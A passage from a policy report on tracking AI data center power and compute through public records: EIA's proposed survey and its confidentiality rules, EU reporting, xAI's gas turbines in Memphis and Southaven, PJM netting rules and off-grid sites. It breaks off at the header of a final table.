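EIA's April letter is the best evidence that Form EIA-872 would be mandatory. Abbey described the pilots as a necessary step toward a nationwide mandatory survey, and TechRepublic's *US Moves Toward Mandatory Data Center Energy Reporting as EIA Pilot Expands* (2026) interpreted EIA's plans the same way. However, the form would be part of EIA's statistics on energy use in commercial buildings, and building owners have been free to decline that program's main survey, which is some evidence that the form would be voluntary.

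EIA is more likely to make the survey mandatory than voluntary, but it could legally do either. It must decide before it issues the form, because the Paperwork Reduction Act requires the form to tell people whether they must answer. EIA also has to send the proposal to OMB after January 26 and allow further comments, so it probably couldn't issue the form before spring.

Some companies might refuse to answer even a mandatory survey. When EIA surveyed cryptocurrency miners, the civil penalty for not answering was a little over $10,000 a day, or about $4 million a year. That might worry the owner of a small data center, but it would be a minor expense for a company spending tens of billions of dollars on a gigawatt campus. A public company, however, would also have to consider the embarrassment of defying a federal agency.

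#### Can 1,400 responses cover every site?

EIA expects 1,400 respondents to file once each and to spend a combined 12,200 hours on the form, at a cost of about $1.16 million. Voltgrid News calculates an average of 8.7 hours per response.

Commercial directories list more than 4,000 data centers in the United States, so 1,400 responses would not cover every building. The gap may be smaller than it looks, because many of the listed sites have less than 1 MW of computers and one response might cover a campus of ten buildings. NERC counted 41,827 MW of active data center load, which would average about 30 MW across 1,400 facilities. That average is plausible for a mix of campuses and single buildings, but rather high if each response covers one building.

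It is also unclear whether a company with many sites would file one response or several. If EIA treats the company as the respondent, a single filing might cover all of its sites, or only one of them as in the pilots. The estimate of 8.7 hours fits a response about one facility better than an inventory of a large cloud provider's whole business, but it is an average and could include a few very long responses.

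Missing the smallest sites would have little effect on a national energy total, because a few large customers use most of the power, as they do in Dominion's territory. But a survey used to look for a hidden site could account for 95% of the industry's electricity and still miss that site.

EIA's list of respondents may be as important as its questions, because a list based on company announcements and commercial databases would miss any site those sources miss. EIA could find more sites by asking utilities to name all their large computing customers, but utilities may resist because, as Senator Warren's office noted, their contracts with data centers are often confidential.

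### What the confidentiality law prevents

EIA plans to protect the survey answers under the Confidential Information Protection and Statistical Efficiency Act of 2018. The law applies when a federal statistical agency collects information only for statistical purposes and promises to keep it confidential. A statistical purpose means describing or analyzing a group without identifying its members.

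Once EIA has made that promise, it may not use an identifiable answer for anything that affects a particular respondent's rights or benefits. The law specifically bars using the answer in regulation, law enforcement or court proceedings. It also bars disclosure under the Freedom of Information Act, which journalists use to request federal records. EIA can release an identifiable answer for another purpose only if the respondent consents. An employee who knowingly discloses one without permission can face up to five years in prison and a $250,000 fine.

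The restriction applies inside the government too. If an operator reports 200,000 accelerators at a site that nobody else knows about, EIA can add the site's electricity use to a national total, but it can't refer the operator to FERC, the Commerce Department or a future AI regulator for investigation.

Confidentiality conflicts with one of Warren and Hawley's reasons for requesting a mandatory survey. They wanted to make sure that seven technology companies kept a White House pledge, signed on March 4, to supply or pay for the power their data centers need. EIA could use Form EIA-872 to report how much power the whole industry generates on site, but it couldn't use a company's confidential answers to show that the company had broken the pledge.

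EIA could have chosen weaker protection. The 1974 act generally requires it to share company-specific information from its ordinary surveys with other federal agencies that need it for official use, so a survey under that act alone could give a regulator company names even if the public saw only totals. Such a survey might also lead to more lawsuits and less candid answers. The cryptocurrency miners had complained that EIA's questions were invasive, and that complaint is harder to sustain when EIA strictly promises secrecy.

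#### Why totals can also disappear

A published total can reveal how much electricity one company uses. Suppose three data centers in a state, each run by a different company, use 900, 40 and 10 gigawatt-hours in a year. If EIA publishes the total of 950, the second operator can subtract its own 40 and estimate that the largest site uses 910, about 1% above the true figure. EIA would normally withhold such a total, and it might also have to withhold another state's figure so that nobody could calculate the missing number from a regional total.

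EIA would probably withhold the total for a state with a large new AI campus and few other data centers, because the total could reveal that campus's energy use. It could publish a total for Northern Virginia with little risk because the region has so many data centers, but that total would reveal very little about any one of them. In the notice, EIA promises national statistics, so it may not publish state figures at all.

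A national total would still help to check existing estimates. The Congressional Research Service's *Data Centers and Their Energy Consumption* (2026) cites Berkeley Lab's estimate that American data centers used about 176 terawatt-hours in 2023, excluding cryptocurrency. The lab's latest report, by Smith and colleagues, projects that data centers will use between 9.5% and 15.3% of American electricity in 2030. If operators reported using much more electricity than the lab's models predicted, either the machines would be running at higher loads than expected or the lab's shipment data would be missing some equipment.

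This comparison is too crude to reveal a single site. A 75 MW data center running constantly uses about 0.66 terawatt-hours a year, or 0.4% of the 2023 total. A 1% error in that total would exceed the consumption of two such sites.

### Power plants get names

EIA handles power plants very differently. It runs ten electric power surveys of companies that produce, transmit, deliver and sell electricity (EIA, 2025). Two of these are useful to compare with the data center form.

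| | Form EIA-860: power plants | Form EIA-861: utilities | Form EIA-872: data centers (proposed) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who reports | Plant owners and operators | Utilities and other electricity sellers | Data centers |
| Minimum size | 1 MW, for plants connected to the grid | None for most utilities, though small ones file a shorter form | 1 MW of computing equipment |
| Future projects | Yes | No | No |
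| What the public sees | Each plant's name, owner, location and capacity | Each utility's sales and customer numbers | Totals for groups of data centers |

The power plant and data center forms both start at 1 MW. EIA publishes power plant data by name, but it would report data centers only as part of a total, however large they are. At Susquehanna in Pennsylvania, for example, the public can read the nuclear plant's capacity and monthly output in EIA's files, but the proposed survey would publish nothing specific about Amazon's campus beside it.

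Power plant owners also have trade secrets. EIA protects some of what they report, such as certain fuel costs, but publishes the basic facts about each plant. A similar rule for data centers could make each site's name, operator, location and capacity public while keeping its chip counts and energy bills confidential. EIA would have to collect the public facts without promising to protect them under the 2018 law.

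### The new law and Form EIA-861

The Bipartisan American Affordability and Jobs Act, which President Trump signed on December 3, 2026, may create another federal record. The law is mainly about permits for energy projects and other infrastructure, and *Congress Approves Bipartisan Energy Permitting Bill, Sends Measure to Trump* (Patel, 2026) described it as an overhaul of federal permitting. The Senate passed it on November 19 by 62 votes to 33, and the House passed it on December 1 by 249 to 176, according to *Trump Enacts Law Making Eligible Data Centers Responsible for Assigned Grid Costs* (EconoTimes, 2026).

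商傳媒 reports that the act also requires EIA to change Form EIA-861 so that it regularly collects data on computing loads. The substitute text that senators put forward in November, the U.S. Senate's *Bipartisan American Affordability and Jobs Act of 2026* (2026), supports this account, as its section 2114 is titled "Collection of data on computational load entities". The section's title doesn't mention Form EIA-861, so that detail depends on 商傳媒, which drew on the legal news service JD Supra.

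The choice of form matters because utilities fill in most of Form EIA-861, so a data center can't avoid this kind of record by ignoring a questionnaire. Utilities already report how much electricity they sell to residential, commercial, industrial and transportation customers, and they know which customers use a lot of power.

The public data from the existing form can already reveal a large new customer in a small area. If a rural cooperative sells 300,000 megawatt-hours a year to businesses, a new 100 MW data center running constantly would add 876,000 megawatt-hours and nearly quadruple those sales. A researcher would notice the jump and could look for the building. The same data center would be much harder to notice among Dominion's sales. The figures also arrive late, because EIA usually publishes them in the autumn of the following year.

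A separate line for computing loads would make these jumps easier to interpret, because the researcher could tell whether the cooperative's new customer was a data center or a steel mill. EIA might ask each utility for only a total, or for a list of sites and the companies that run them. The word "entities" in the Senate's title could fit either version. A total for a utility with one data center would effectively show how much electricity that data center bought, unless EIA decided to withhold it.

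Two kinds of customer would still be hard to measure. In the parts of Texas with retail competition, a data center's consumption may be included only in its retailer's statewide sales total. A site that generates its own power may buy little from any utility. Form EIA-872 would be better for sites with their own generation because EIA can ask the operator about all of the site's energy sources.

EIA could learn more by comparing the two forms. Suppose utilities in one state reported selling 60 terawatt-hours to computing sites over a year, while operators in that state reported buying only 52. The 8 terawatt-hour difference would equal about 900 MW of continuous demand. Some of it might come from different definitions or from sites below 1 MW, but a gap that large would give EIA a good reason to look for missing respondents. EIA could do this to improve its statistics, but it still couldn't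 give the operators' confidential answers to a regulator.

The act may also make utilities keep better files of their own. EconoTimes reports that a utility must obtain financial guarantees or other funding from the operator before it builds or upgrades infrastructure for a data center or cryptocurrency mine. FERC has until early March 2027 to propose rules on how to share the costs. The act covers AI data centers and sites that provide software services, so utilities will have to work out which of their customers are computing facilities. An investigator with access to a utility's file could use the guarantees to trace an obscure project company to the business that is paying for it.

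### The European Union's reporting scheme

The European Union's 2023 Energy Efficiency Directive already requires reporting from data centers with at least 500 kilowatts of installed computing demand, half of EIA's proposed threshold. Operators send their data to a European database every year, directly or through their national government. The first reports were due in September 2024. The data include each site's name, owner, operator, location, energy use, water use and floor area. The directive exempts data centers that serve only defense or civil protection.

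Only about a third of eligible data centers reported in the first round. This may be partly because the system was new and national governments were slow to enforce it, but it shows that a legal duty to report doesn't by itself produce a complete list. If EIA sent 1,400 mandatory forms and got the same response rate, it would receive fewer than 500 answers.

The European rules also keep information about individual data centers confidential. The European Commission, which runs the database, publishes only totals for each country and for the whole union, although officials can have files that name a site's owner and operator. The EU's secrecy rule protects companies' commercial interests, whereas the American one is part of a statistical law that separates the data from regulation altogether.

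The European Commission wants to use the data for regulation. In September 2026 it proposed a sustainability label for data centers, which *The EU will force data centers to disclose their energy and water* (Holt, 2026) described as a step toward minimum performance standards. The proposal then entered a two-month scrutiny period, according to DCD's *European Commission proposes energy and water efficiency disclosure rules for data centers*. If the labels identify individual buildings, they could make public some of the information now hidden in the database. A reader might then learn that a building uses a lot of electricity and very little water, but would still need another source to find out whose models it runs.

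## xAI in Memphis and Southaven: computing power ahead of the grid connection

xAI, the company that Elon Musk founded and that makes the Grok chatbot, has opened three data centers along the Tennessee-Mississippi border since 2024. It calls them Colossus 1, 2 and 3. None of them had enough utility power for its chips when it started, and xAI made up the difference with gas turbines, many of them on trailers. SpaceX, Musk's rocket company, bought xAI in February 2026.

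The local utility spoke openly about xAI, and environmental groups photographed the turbines from above, so outsiders can compare the power the utility supplied with the power the chips needed. This is rarely possible in Texas or PJM.

### The first site in Memphis

The Greater Memphis Chamber, a business group, announced the project on June 5, 2024, according to local television station WREG. xAI would fill a former Electrolux appliance factory in southwest Memphis with computers, and the city's public utility, Memphis Light, Gas and Water (MLGW), expected them to need about 150 MW.

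MLGW could not supply that much yet. MLGW's *Community Q&A on xAI* (2024) shows that the existing substation could provide 8 MW immediately and 50 MW by August 1, with a new 150 MW substation to follow in 2025. Going beyond 50 MW also required a $1.7 million upgrade to a transmission line, according to MLGW's *xAi Project Quick Facts*. The board of the Tennessee Valley Authority (TVA), the federally owned company that supplies MLGW's power, had to approve the larger load.

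xAI switched on its first chips in July 2024. It was installing 100,000 of NVIDIA's H100s. Measured AI, in *xAI's Colossus Cluster*, puts their demand at about 130 MW, while experts whom Tom's Hardware cites estimated 155 MW. At those rates, 8 MW would run only 5,000 to 6,000 chips. Even 50 MW would run little more than a third of them.

TVA's board approved 150 MW for xAI on November 7, 2024. Louisville Public Media (2024) reported that, according to TVA's chief executive, xAI had committed to installing batteries and showing that it could reduce its demand on 30 minutes' notice. But the new substation wasn't supplying power in January 2025, when Fortune (2025) reported that xAI had already requested another 150 MW and was publicly discussing a much larger expansion.

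The substation came into service on May 1, 2025. A few days later, MLGW (2025) reported that xAI was receiving 150 MW, 8 MW from the old substation and 142 MW from the new one. By then the site had 200,000 chips, according to Tom's Hardware's *Musk’s Colossus is fully operational with 200,000 GPUs backed by Tesla batteries*. At the earlier rates, those chips would need 260 to 310 MW, so the connection covered about half of the demand. MLGW hoped to supply the second 150 MW by December, but TVA's board didn't authorize it until February 2026, as WHVO's *TVA board votes to extend operations at two major coal plants* reported.

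### How outsiders found the turbines

In July 2024, a technology news site reported on turbines at the factory, apparently relying on satellite images that an unaffiliated user had posted on X. That month, the Southern Environmental Law Center (SELC), a legal nonprofit, asked the county for its records. The county replied on August 1 that its health department, which issues air permits, had no applications for the address. The Daily Memphian's *Permits not required for temporary xAI turbines* (2024) confirmed that the turbines had no air permit.

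In an August 26 letter to the health department, Memphis Community Against Pollution's *xAI's Turbines Likely Require Air Permits* (2024), SELC and local groups reported counting at least 18 turbines in commercial satellite images. Four were a 16 MW model recognizable from the property line, and the other 14 were reportedly 2.5 MW each, for a total of about 100 MW.

Adding the utility's 50 MW gives 150 MW, enough for roughly 97,000 to 115,000 H100s. Combining the two figures could have given an observer quite an accurate estimate of the size of xAI's first phase. Counting only the utility's supply would have missed about two-thirds of it.

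The turbines may have arrived earlier. Pallone (2026), the senior Democrat on the House energy committee, wrote that xAI had installed at least 16 by June 12, 2024, a week after the announcement. The date is uncertain because he wrote in the same passage that the fleet grew to 35 between June 2025 and March 2026, but SELC had already counted 35 by the spring of 2025.

SELC took thermal images for that later count because running turbines give off heat that parked ones don't. Local officials said that xAI was operating only 15 turbines, but nearly all 35 were running, according to Southern Environmental Law Center (2025). Willison (2025) gives the number emitting heat as 33.

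MLGW said it had no role in the turbines and no authority over power a customer generates behind the meter. But it also runs the city's gas network, and xAI had paid for a larger connection to the gas main. Each 16 MW turbine burns about 154 million British thermal units (Btu) of gas an hour at full output. MLGW could therefore have used its gas deliveries to estimate roughly how much electricity xAI was generating, even though its electricity meters recorded none of it.

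### The second site and the power plant across the state line

In February 2025, xAI bought a warehouse on Tulane Road in Memphis, close to the Mississippi border, for Colossus 2. According to MLGW's May update, xAI had initially requested 260 MW for the site and discussed up to 1.1 GW, but had not submitted a final request. The utility had not studied the 260 MW request. On July 22, MLGW (2025) stated that it was supplying about 0.5 MW to the address under an ordinary service agreement and was not powering the supercomputer.

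xAI had found another source of power in Southaven, Mississippi, about a mile to the south. Its subsidiary MZX Tech bought a former Duke Energy power plant there in July. Southaven's mayor confirmed on August 1 that the plant would probably supply Colossus 2, according to Daily Memphian's *Southaven mayor on xAI, more MLGW customers eligible for cutoff* (2025).

xAI started bringing in turbines the same day. NAACP's *Notice of Intent to Sue for Violations of the Clean Air Act* (2026) reconstructs what followed from emails between xAI's consultant and the Mississippi Department of Environmental Quality, which public records requests had brought to light. (The NAACP is a civil rights organization.) In August the consultant reported three turbines on site and a plan for 16. The plan grew to 17 and then 18 in September, and the consultant reported in December that nine more were coming.

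The regulator's information was sometimes out of date. Court filings that Pallone cites show 18 turbines on site by August 29, eight days before the consultant described a plan for 17 in total.

Aerial photographs confirmed 18 turbines on October 31, and a thermal camera showed at least nine of them running. Those nine could generate about 180 MW by the consultant's September ratings, a little less than the 210 MW that Measured AI gives for the first 110,000 chips at Colossus 2. Something large was already using power, but the thermal images don't show how much power the turbines were producing or whether xAI was training a model rather than testing equipment.

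Musk announced on January 17, 2026 that Colossus 2 was operational and called it the first gigawatt training cluster. Satellite images from February showed 27 turbines that could generate about 495 MW in total. Since the site had almost no utility power, it was almost certainly using less than half a gigawatt. Researchers can therefore count turbines to detect exaggerated claims as well as unannounced projects.

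The fleet then grew quickly, to 57 turbines by May 9 and 60 in June, with at least 1,445 MW of capacity, according to xAI's figures in court filings. Colossus 3 had also opened in a Southaven warehouse across the road from Colossus 2. Measured AI estimates that the computers needed about 450 MW at Colossus 2 and 250 MW at Colossus 3, or 700 MW in total.

The 450 MW figure may be too low. Measured AI puts Colossus 2 at about 350,000 chips, which would need nearly 670 MW if each used as much power as those in the first batch. Cooling would add to either figure. Even so, the turbines could probably generate considerably more power than the computers were using, perhaps because xAI wanted spares and planned to add chips. A turbine count, like a grid request, gives an upper limit on a site's computing capacity.

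The table compares the utility's supply with the chips' estimated power needs. The estimates cover only the computers and assume that all of them are running.

| Date | Site | Utility supply | Chips' estimated need | Turbines on site | Turbines with permits |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| July 2024 | Colossus 1 | 8 MW | 130–155 MW | Reported but not reliably counted | 0 |
| August 2024 | Colossus 1 | Up to 50 MW | 130–155 MW | At least 18 | 0 |
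| May 2025 | Colossus 1 | 150 MW | 260–310 MW | 35 in the spring | 0 |
| July 2025 | Colossus 1 | 150 MW | 260–310 MW | 24 | 15 |
| Early 2026 | Colossus 2 | No firm supply | 210 MW for the first batch | 27 | 0 |
| June 2026 | Colossus 2 and 3 | No firm supply | About 700 MW | 60 | 0 of these 60 |

Mississippi granted a permit in March 2026 for a separate set of 41 turbines, which will form a permanent plant on the Southaven site.

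### Whether temporary turbines need permits

In Memphis, xAI defended the turbines as temporary. A source close to the company told the Daily Memphian that xAI could run them for 364 days without a permit, and xAI's consultant repeated the argument at a 2025 webinar. The health department also treated the turbines as exempt, but Pallone writes that it never made clear which exemption applied.

xAI did apply for a permit for 15 turbines in January 2025, and the department approved it on July 2. Thermal images from the day before showed 24 on site, according to Ars Technica's *xAI data center gets air permit to run 15 turbines*. xAI said that its pollution controls would make the facility the lowest-emitting of its kind in the country, WREG reported. The NAACP and other groups appealed the permit. Some of the extra turbines were already on their way out. Greater Memphis Chamber's *Temporary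 Natural Gas Turbines Being Demobilized and Removed Over Next Two Months* had said in May that about half of the operating turbines would stay until the second substation was ready.

The legal argument depends on the Clean Air Act's definition of a stationary source of pollution, which leaves out "nonroad engines". Some portable engines qualify as nonroad if they stay at a site for less than a year. But SELC pointed out in its 2024 letter that the act doesn't count an engine as nonroad if it is subject to federal standards for new stationary sources. Those standards apply to turbines that can burn more than 10 million Btu an hour. The four large turbines in Memphis could each burn about 155 million, and SELC estimated about 25 million for each of the small ones. The standards also cover a turbine on a trailer, as long as it can't propel itself.

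On July 29, 2025, Mississippi's regulator nevertheless agreed with xAI that the Southaven turbines would be exempt because each would remain on a trailer and stay for less than 12 months.

The federal government has taken conflicting positions. In a January 2026 rule, the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) wrote that it had always regulated combustion turbines, even portable ones, as stationary sources, and warned that exempting them could leave them without any emission standards. Floodlight's *We caught Elon Musk's AI company flouting EPA rules* shows drone footage of the Southaven turbines running nearly two weeks later. By April, EPA had taken no action against xAI, according to the Senate Environment and Public Works Committee's *xAI operated dozens of unpermitted gas turbines in vulnerable communities*. The Justice Department then sided with xAI in court.

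The NAACP sued xAI and MZX Tech in federal court in Mississippi in April 2026. The NAACP wants the court to order pollution controls and impose penalties of up to $124,426 a day for each violation. On June 15, xAI asked the court to dismiss the case, and the Justice Department asked to join the case in order to end it. The department argued that the suit threatened AI innovation and national security, because the military uses Grok.

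Judge Debra Brown ruled on October 19 that the government could join the NAACP's pollution suit against xAI but could not end it on its own authority, according to *DOJ's xAI dismissal power rejected in NAACP pollution suit* (The Dispute Index, 2026). The Justice Department responded by filing a claim against the NAACP, asking the court to declare that the department has that power (Moltzen, *Trump administration sues NAACP to kill pollution case against xAI*, 2026).

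On October 30, Brown also rejected xAI's request. Stan (2026) reports in *xAI loses bid to dismiss NAACP lawsuit over Mississippi gas turbines* that she ruled the turbines were not mobile sources and the state regulator's opinion did not bind the court. The case can now proceed, but Brown has not decided whether xAI broke the law. xAI has asked a federal appeals court to pause the case, according to Bot Mutiny's *xAI Loses Bid to Dismiss NAACP Turbine Lawsuit* (2026).

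A company that needs a permit before it installs turbines must tell the regulator in advance how many it wants, how large they are and where they will go. Under Mississippi's exemption, xAI's first notice omitted the number and model, which the regulator learned by asking. If other courts adopt Brown's reading, air permit files could become a much earlier sign of new data centers that start on temporary power.

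### Which records came first

xAI's ownership was never secret. The chamber named the company when it announced the first site, and local newspapers reported the second within days of the purchase. The end users were harder to identify. In May and June 2026, Anthropic agreed to rent about 325,000 chips at Colossus 1 and 2, and Google agreed to rent about 110,000. The public learned this from the companies' announcements and SpaceX's financial filings. The utility's customer in Memphis is an xAI subsidiary, CTC Property, and MZX Tech owns the Southaven plant, so neither name would lead an investigator to these tenants.

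Images were clearly better than grid records at showing when the computing started. Satellite images showed the Memphis turbines in July 2024, more than nine months before the new substation came into service. At Colossus 2, the thermal camera recorded running turbines 11 weeks before Musk's announcement, and the utility's records would never have shown the site starting up. The public may not have benefited from that lead, because the NAACP's notice with the October images is dated four weeks after the announcement.

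Air permit files were less useful at first. xAI didn't apply for its first Memphis permit until about six months after the chips started running. In Southaven, the regulator had a permit application for the permanent plant in July 2025, before the temporary turbines arrived, but did not publish a draft permit for comment until January 2026.

An observer could have judged the size of xAI's sites from the utility's information at least as early as from the images, by looking at how much power xAI had requested rather than how much it received. MLGW had disclosed the 150 MW request by July 2024, about when the first satellite reports appeared. The second request was public by January 2025, before SELC's thermal images. Three months before any turbines reached Southaven, MLGW also mentioned the talks over up to 1.1 GW for Tulane Road.

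MLGW was unusually open, however. ERCOT would have added the same requests to an anonymous total, and PJM would probably have kept the customer's name confidential. The Tulane Road request also looked speculative, since xAI had not finalized it, MLGW had not studied it, and its size ranged from 260 MW to 1.1 GW. An investigator who used PJM's tests for firm demand to remove speculative projects would therefore have excluded Colossus 2 in the summer of 2025, just before xAI began delivering the turbines.

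## On-site and off-grid power: which records disappear and which remain

Many developers now plan to generate their own power, as xAI did. *Bypassing the Grid*, a report by the energy project tracker Cleanview, counted 46 such data centers in the United States in February 2026, with a combined capacity of 56 GW. By the middle of the year, the total had grown to 59 sites and about 90 GW, according to Thomas in the updated report. Their share of planned American data center capacity still fell from about 30% to a little over 25%, because developers announced even more capacity that would rely on the grid.

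Only about 2 GW of the 90 GW was running, and three-quarters of those 2 GW belonged to xAI. Another 36% had permits, and 60% existed only as announcements or early plans. Bloomberg Government's *Data Centers Plan to Boost On-Site Gas Power 57-Fold, BNEF Says* (2026) reported in March that 114 GW of on-site gas power was planned worldwide and 2 GW was operating, with almost 90% of the projects in the United States.

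Forecasters expect developers to build much less on-site power than they have announced. *Behind-the-meter generation forecast* (Haubert, 2026) summarizes an estimate by the energy data company Enverus that on-site power will serve 22.5 GW of new American data center demand from 2026 to 2030. That is a quarter of the capacity in Thomas's list, but about 36% of the total data center capacity Enverus expects developers to add.

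Cleanview found its projects through permits, company filings, utility filings and press releases, so its count can't include a project that left none of these. The count still shows that a site can avoid the load queue and leave many other records.

### Four arrangements

How much of a site the grid records show depends on its connection. Take a data center that uses 300 MW:

- With **on-site generation and a full grid connection**, it can draw all 300 MW from the grid. At Stargate Abilene, a Texas campus that Crusoe is building for OpenAI, about 1 GW of gas generation lets training start before the full connection is ready. The turbines can become backup later.
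- With **on-site generation and a small connection**, it makes most of its power and uses the grid for the rest, or for emergencies.
- With **co-location**, it takes power directly from a power plant that usually has its own grid connection.
- An **off-grid site** has no connection at all.

The table applies the main American rules to each arrangement. The NERC and EIA rows describe proposals that are not yet in force.

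| Rule | Full connection | Small connection (40 MW of 300) | Co-location | Off-grid |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Texas large-load law | Caught | Probably caught at full size, but the text is ambiguous | Public review beside most existing plants, none beside new ones | Missed |
| PJM forecast and registry | Caught | Caught at a reduced size or missed | Caught through the power plant's agreement with PJM | Missed |
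| FERC's suggested large-load definition | Caught if new and above 69 kV | Missed if only grid demand counts | Left to separate PJM orders | Missed |
| NERC register | Caught at 100 kV or above | Depends mainly on the voltage | Caught at 100 kV or above | Missed |
| EIA data center survey | Caught | Caught | Caught | Caught in principle |

EIA's survey is the exception because its 1 MW threshold refers to the design capacity of the computing equipment, regardless of where the power comes from. Off-grid data centers are difficult to find, however, because they are not utility customers. EIA would need to learn about such a site from some other record before sending it a form.

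### A 300 MW site that asks for 40 MW

Suppose a developer installs gas engines that supply 260 MW of a site's demand and asks the utility for the other 40 MW. At 2.5 kilowatts per chip, the site could hold 120,000 Rubin chips, but an observer who saw only the grid request would estimate 16,000. The observer would also estimate that a training run of 10^26 operations in 16-bit arithmetic would take about 45 days, when the site could finish it in 6.

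In Texas, the result depends on how officials read the large-load law. The Texas Legislature applied the law's standards to customers requesting a connection "where the total load at a single site" would exceed the 75 MW threshold, which seems to cover this developer's 300 MW site. But under the same section, a large load customer "includes" someone who requests "an interconnection that exceeds the demand threshold", and this developer is requesting only 40 MW. The broader reading, which counts the site's total load, looks stronger because the first passage sets the scope of the standards and "includes" does not normally limit a definition.

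If the broader reading is right, and the engines can't export power, the developer must also report them as backup generation, because they serve 87% of the site's demand. ERCOT would then learn the site's real size. On the narrower reading, ERCOT would see a medium load of 40 MW. The governor's audit would still cover the site if it had not yet switched on.

In PJM's territory, the utility might never mention the project, because a 40 MW request is below the forecast's 50 MW threshold. The registry has the same threshold, so it would include this site only if PJM counts all the power the site uses, not just what it takes from the grid. NERC's proposed threshold refers to total connected load, which favors including the site, but NERC would also require a connection at 100 kV or above. A utility can often supply 40 MW at 69 kV, which would keep the site off the register whatever its size.

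### Netting in PJM

Until recently, PJM's own rules reduced the size of such sites on paper. Under a practice called netting, which FERC approved in 2004, a utility or other transmission customer could subtract on-site generation from the load it reported. For the 300 MW site:

load PJM saw = 300 MW used − 260 MW generated on site = 40 MW

PJM charged for transmission and planned the grid based on the 40 MW. FERC's *Order on Rehearing, Clarification, Compliance Filing, and Paper Hearing* (2026) explains that this became a problem because PJM still had to serve the whole load if the engines failed, although it had not planned lines or bought reserves for it. The rules had no upper limit. PJM told FERC it had designed them for much smaller customers, such as a warehouse with solar panels.

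On December 18, 2025, FERC ruled that netting on this scale was unjust and ordered PJM to set a limit. PJM proposed 50 MW, and FERC accepted that figure on June 18, 2026. PJM had wanted to apply the limit to the capacity of the generators and to bar larger sites from netting altogether. FERC rejected both ideas. The limit applies to the load, and a larger site can still subtract the first 50 MW:

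load PJM sees = 300 MW used − 50 MW maximum = 250 MW

Some industrial customers argued that companies should pay only for their actual use of the grid. Owners of on-site generation suggested a limit of 200 MW, at which PJM would see only 100 MW of the example site. Constellation, which owns power plants, thought even 50 MW was too high. FERC chose 50 MW because it lets PJM plan for more of the load it might have to serve.

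A frontier training run can still fit under a 50 MW limit, since a data center that uses 50 MW and generates all of it can net to zero. On-site generation with a contract in place by December 18, 2025 can also keep the unlimited rules, even if it was not yet fully operating, according to National Law Review's *FERC Takes Further Action on Co-Located Load, Behind-the-Meter Generation, and Large Load* (2026). Those rules apply for the length of the contract, including any existing right to renew. PJM has suggested that fuel and maintenance contracts might qualify.

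Customers can also choose transmission service with "firm contract demand", in which the site reserves a fixed amount, say 40 MW, and installs controls that stop it from drawing more. Because the controls enforce that limit, PJM can go back to planning for 40 MW. A customer can even reserve 0 MW of non-firm service, which PJM may interrupt.

These services leave more of a site's demand on record than netting did. Customers on either kind of contract demand service pay for some grid services based on gross demand, which is everything the site uses, so PJM needs to know about all 300 MW to bill the example site. FERC also told PJM to require adequate metering and live data. For an investigator, the billing record would be a much better source than the forecast.

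The public would see far less. FERC told PJM to publish an annual report on the new services and suggested that it give totals for each zone, which would not identify individual sites. The start date is uncertain because PJM proposed June 2029 and FERC urged it to consider an earlier date.

According to the Troutman Energy Report, Commissioner Judy Chang worried that sites taking little or no transmission service might leave other customers to pay for the grid. FERC left open the possibility of an extra charge. Such a charge would give PJM another reason to measure these sites accurately, but it would also further encourage developers to leave the grid.

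### Naming the customer at a power plant

The December and June orders also changed the rules for co-location. According to the Troutman Energy Report, FERC found that PJM had no clear terms for these arrangements and that the companies that own its transmission lines handled them differently. A plant owner that wants to supply a data center must now specify the customer that will take transmission service on the data center's behalf. If the plant is already connected to the grid, the owner must notify PJM publicly.

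This notice should reveal where a large new load is going, because the plant's location is already public. It may not reveal the data center company, since the transmission customer is often a utility. The Texas review was more useful for identifying companies in at least one case, the July wind farm decision. Utility Dive reported that Crusoe is the developer and that a company called Ensign is the customer that plans to operate the site. If Ensign has tenants, they could still be unknown.

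A plant owner in PJM that doesn't want to name a customer can also disconnect the plant from PJM and supply the data center off-grid. The disclosure rule therefore works only while the grid connection is worth more to the owner than secrecy. The connection is usually worth more if the plant sells to many buyers, but the owner of a new plant built for one data center gives up less by disconnecting.

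### Sites with no connection

Two of the largest off-grid projects rely on thousands of small gas engines. The Monarch Compute Campus in Mason County, West Virginia, has a planned first phase of 2 GW. Its power developer, American Intelligence & Power Corporation, ordered 2 GW of Caterpillar generators in January 2026, for delivery between September 2026 and August 2027. Microsoft and the cloud company Nscale have signed a deal for 1.35 GW of the site, so the public knows at least two of the companies involved.

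Joule Capital Partners is planning an even larger campus in Millard County, Utah. It arranged to buy 4 GW of Caterpillar generators and aimed to have 455 MW of equipment available by the end of 2026, growing to 12 GW by 2032. Thomas reported in mid-2026 that the buildings would not be ready until 2027 and that Joule had not signed a tenant. Without a tenant, even complete records could not have identified the end user at that stage.

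Some sites are off-grid only temporarily. Meta's data center in El Paso, Texas, will have 813 small generators with a combined capacity of 366 MW. They will serve only Meta for the first five years. The local utility may then connect them to its grid, but the Texas large-load standards still would not apply because El Paso is outside ERCOT's region.

ERCOT told Utility Dive that sites with no grid connection may still have to register with the PUCT. According to EnergyBot's undated summary, *Interconnection Standards in Texas*, owners of at least 1 MW of generation must register, including those that make power for their own use. If the PUCT applies this requirement to off-grid data centers, it would have a list of the companies that own their generators. But the owner could be a specialist power company with no role in the computing.

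#### Laws that remove other records

Ohio's House Bill 15, signed in 2025, created a 45-day approval process for behind-the-meter power plants. Thomas reports that the process requires no public notice, hearing, or consultation with local officials. The state still receives an application, but residents may not learn about the plant until construction starts. New Mexico's House Bill 93, also from 2025, lets operators of small private grids avoid the state's renewable energy requirements. This makes gas-powered sites easier to build but doesn't directly hide them.

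In 2025, New Hampshire exempted off-grid electricity providers from regulation as public utilities. In January 2026, Senator Tom Cotton introduced the DATA Act, a bill that would exempt new off-grid suppliers from federal electricity regulation. Supporters reasonably argue that a supplier with no connection to the grid can't raise other customers' bills or cause blackouts, but such exemptions also remove a regulator that could request information. The Pennsylvania commission, for example, was able to request FirstEnergy's large-customer contracts because it regulates the company.

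These plants may also be missing from the hourly data EPA publishes under the Acid Rain Program, which limits emissions from power plants and requires larger units to report their emissions and output. A company asked EPA whether the program would cover about 500 MW of turbines and engines built only to power a neighboring data center. Szabo (2026), in *Clarification of Acid Rain Program Regulatory Provisions Concerning Islanded Power Generation Facilities*, answered that the program does not apply to plants with no connection to the grid. The program's rules rely on a 1990 federal form for companies that generate power mainly for the public, and EPA interprets generating for the public as requiring a grid connection.

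If regulators follow Szabo's memo, the public won't get the hourly data on power plant output that would have shown when an off-grid data center's computers started and roughly how much power they used. The memo is not a final decision about any plant, and state rules may differ.

### The records that remain

An off-grid data center still needs generators, fuel and permission to pollute the air. The table lists the main records that result.

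| Record | What it reveals | When | About whom |
|---|---|---|---|
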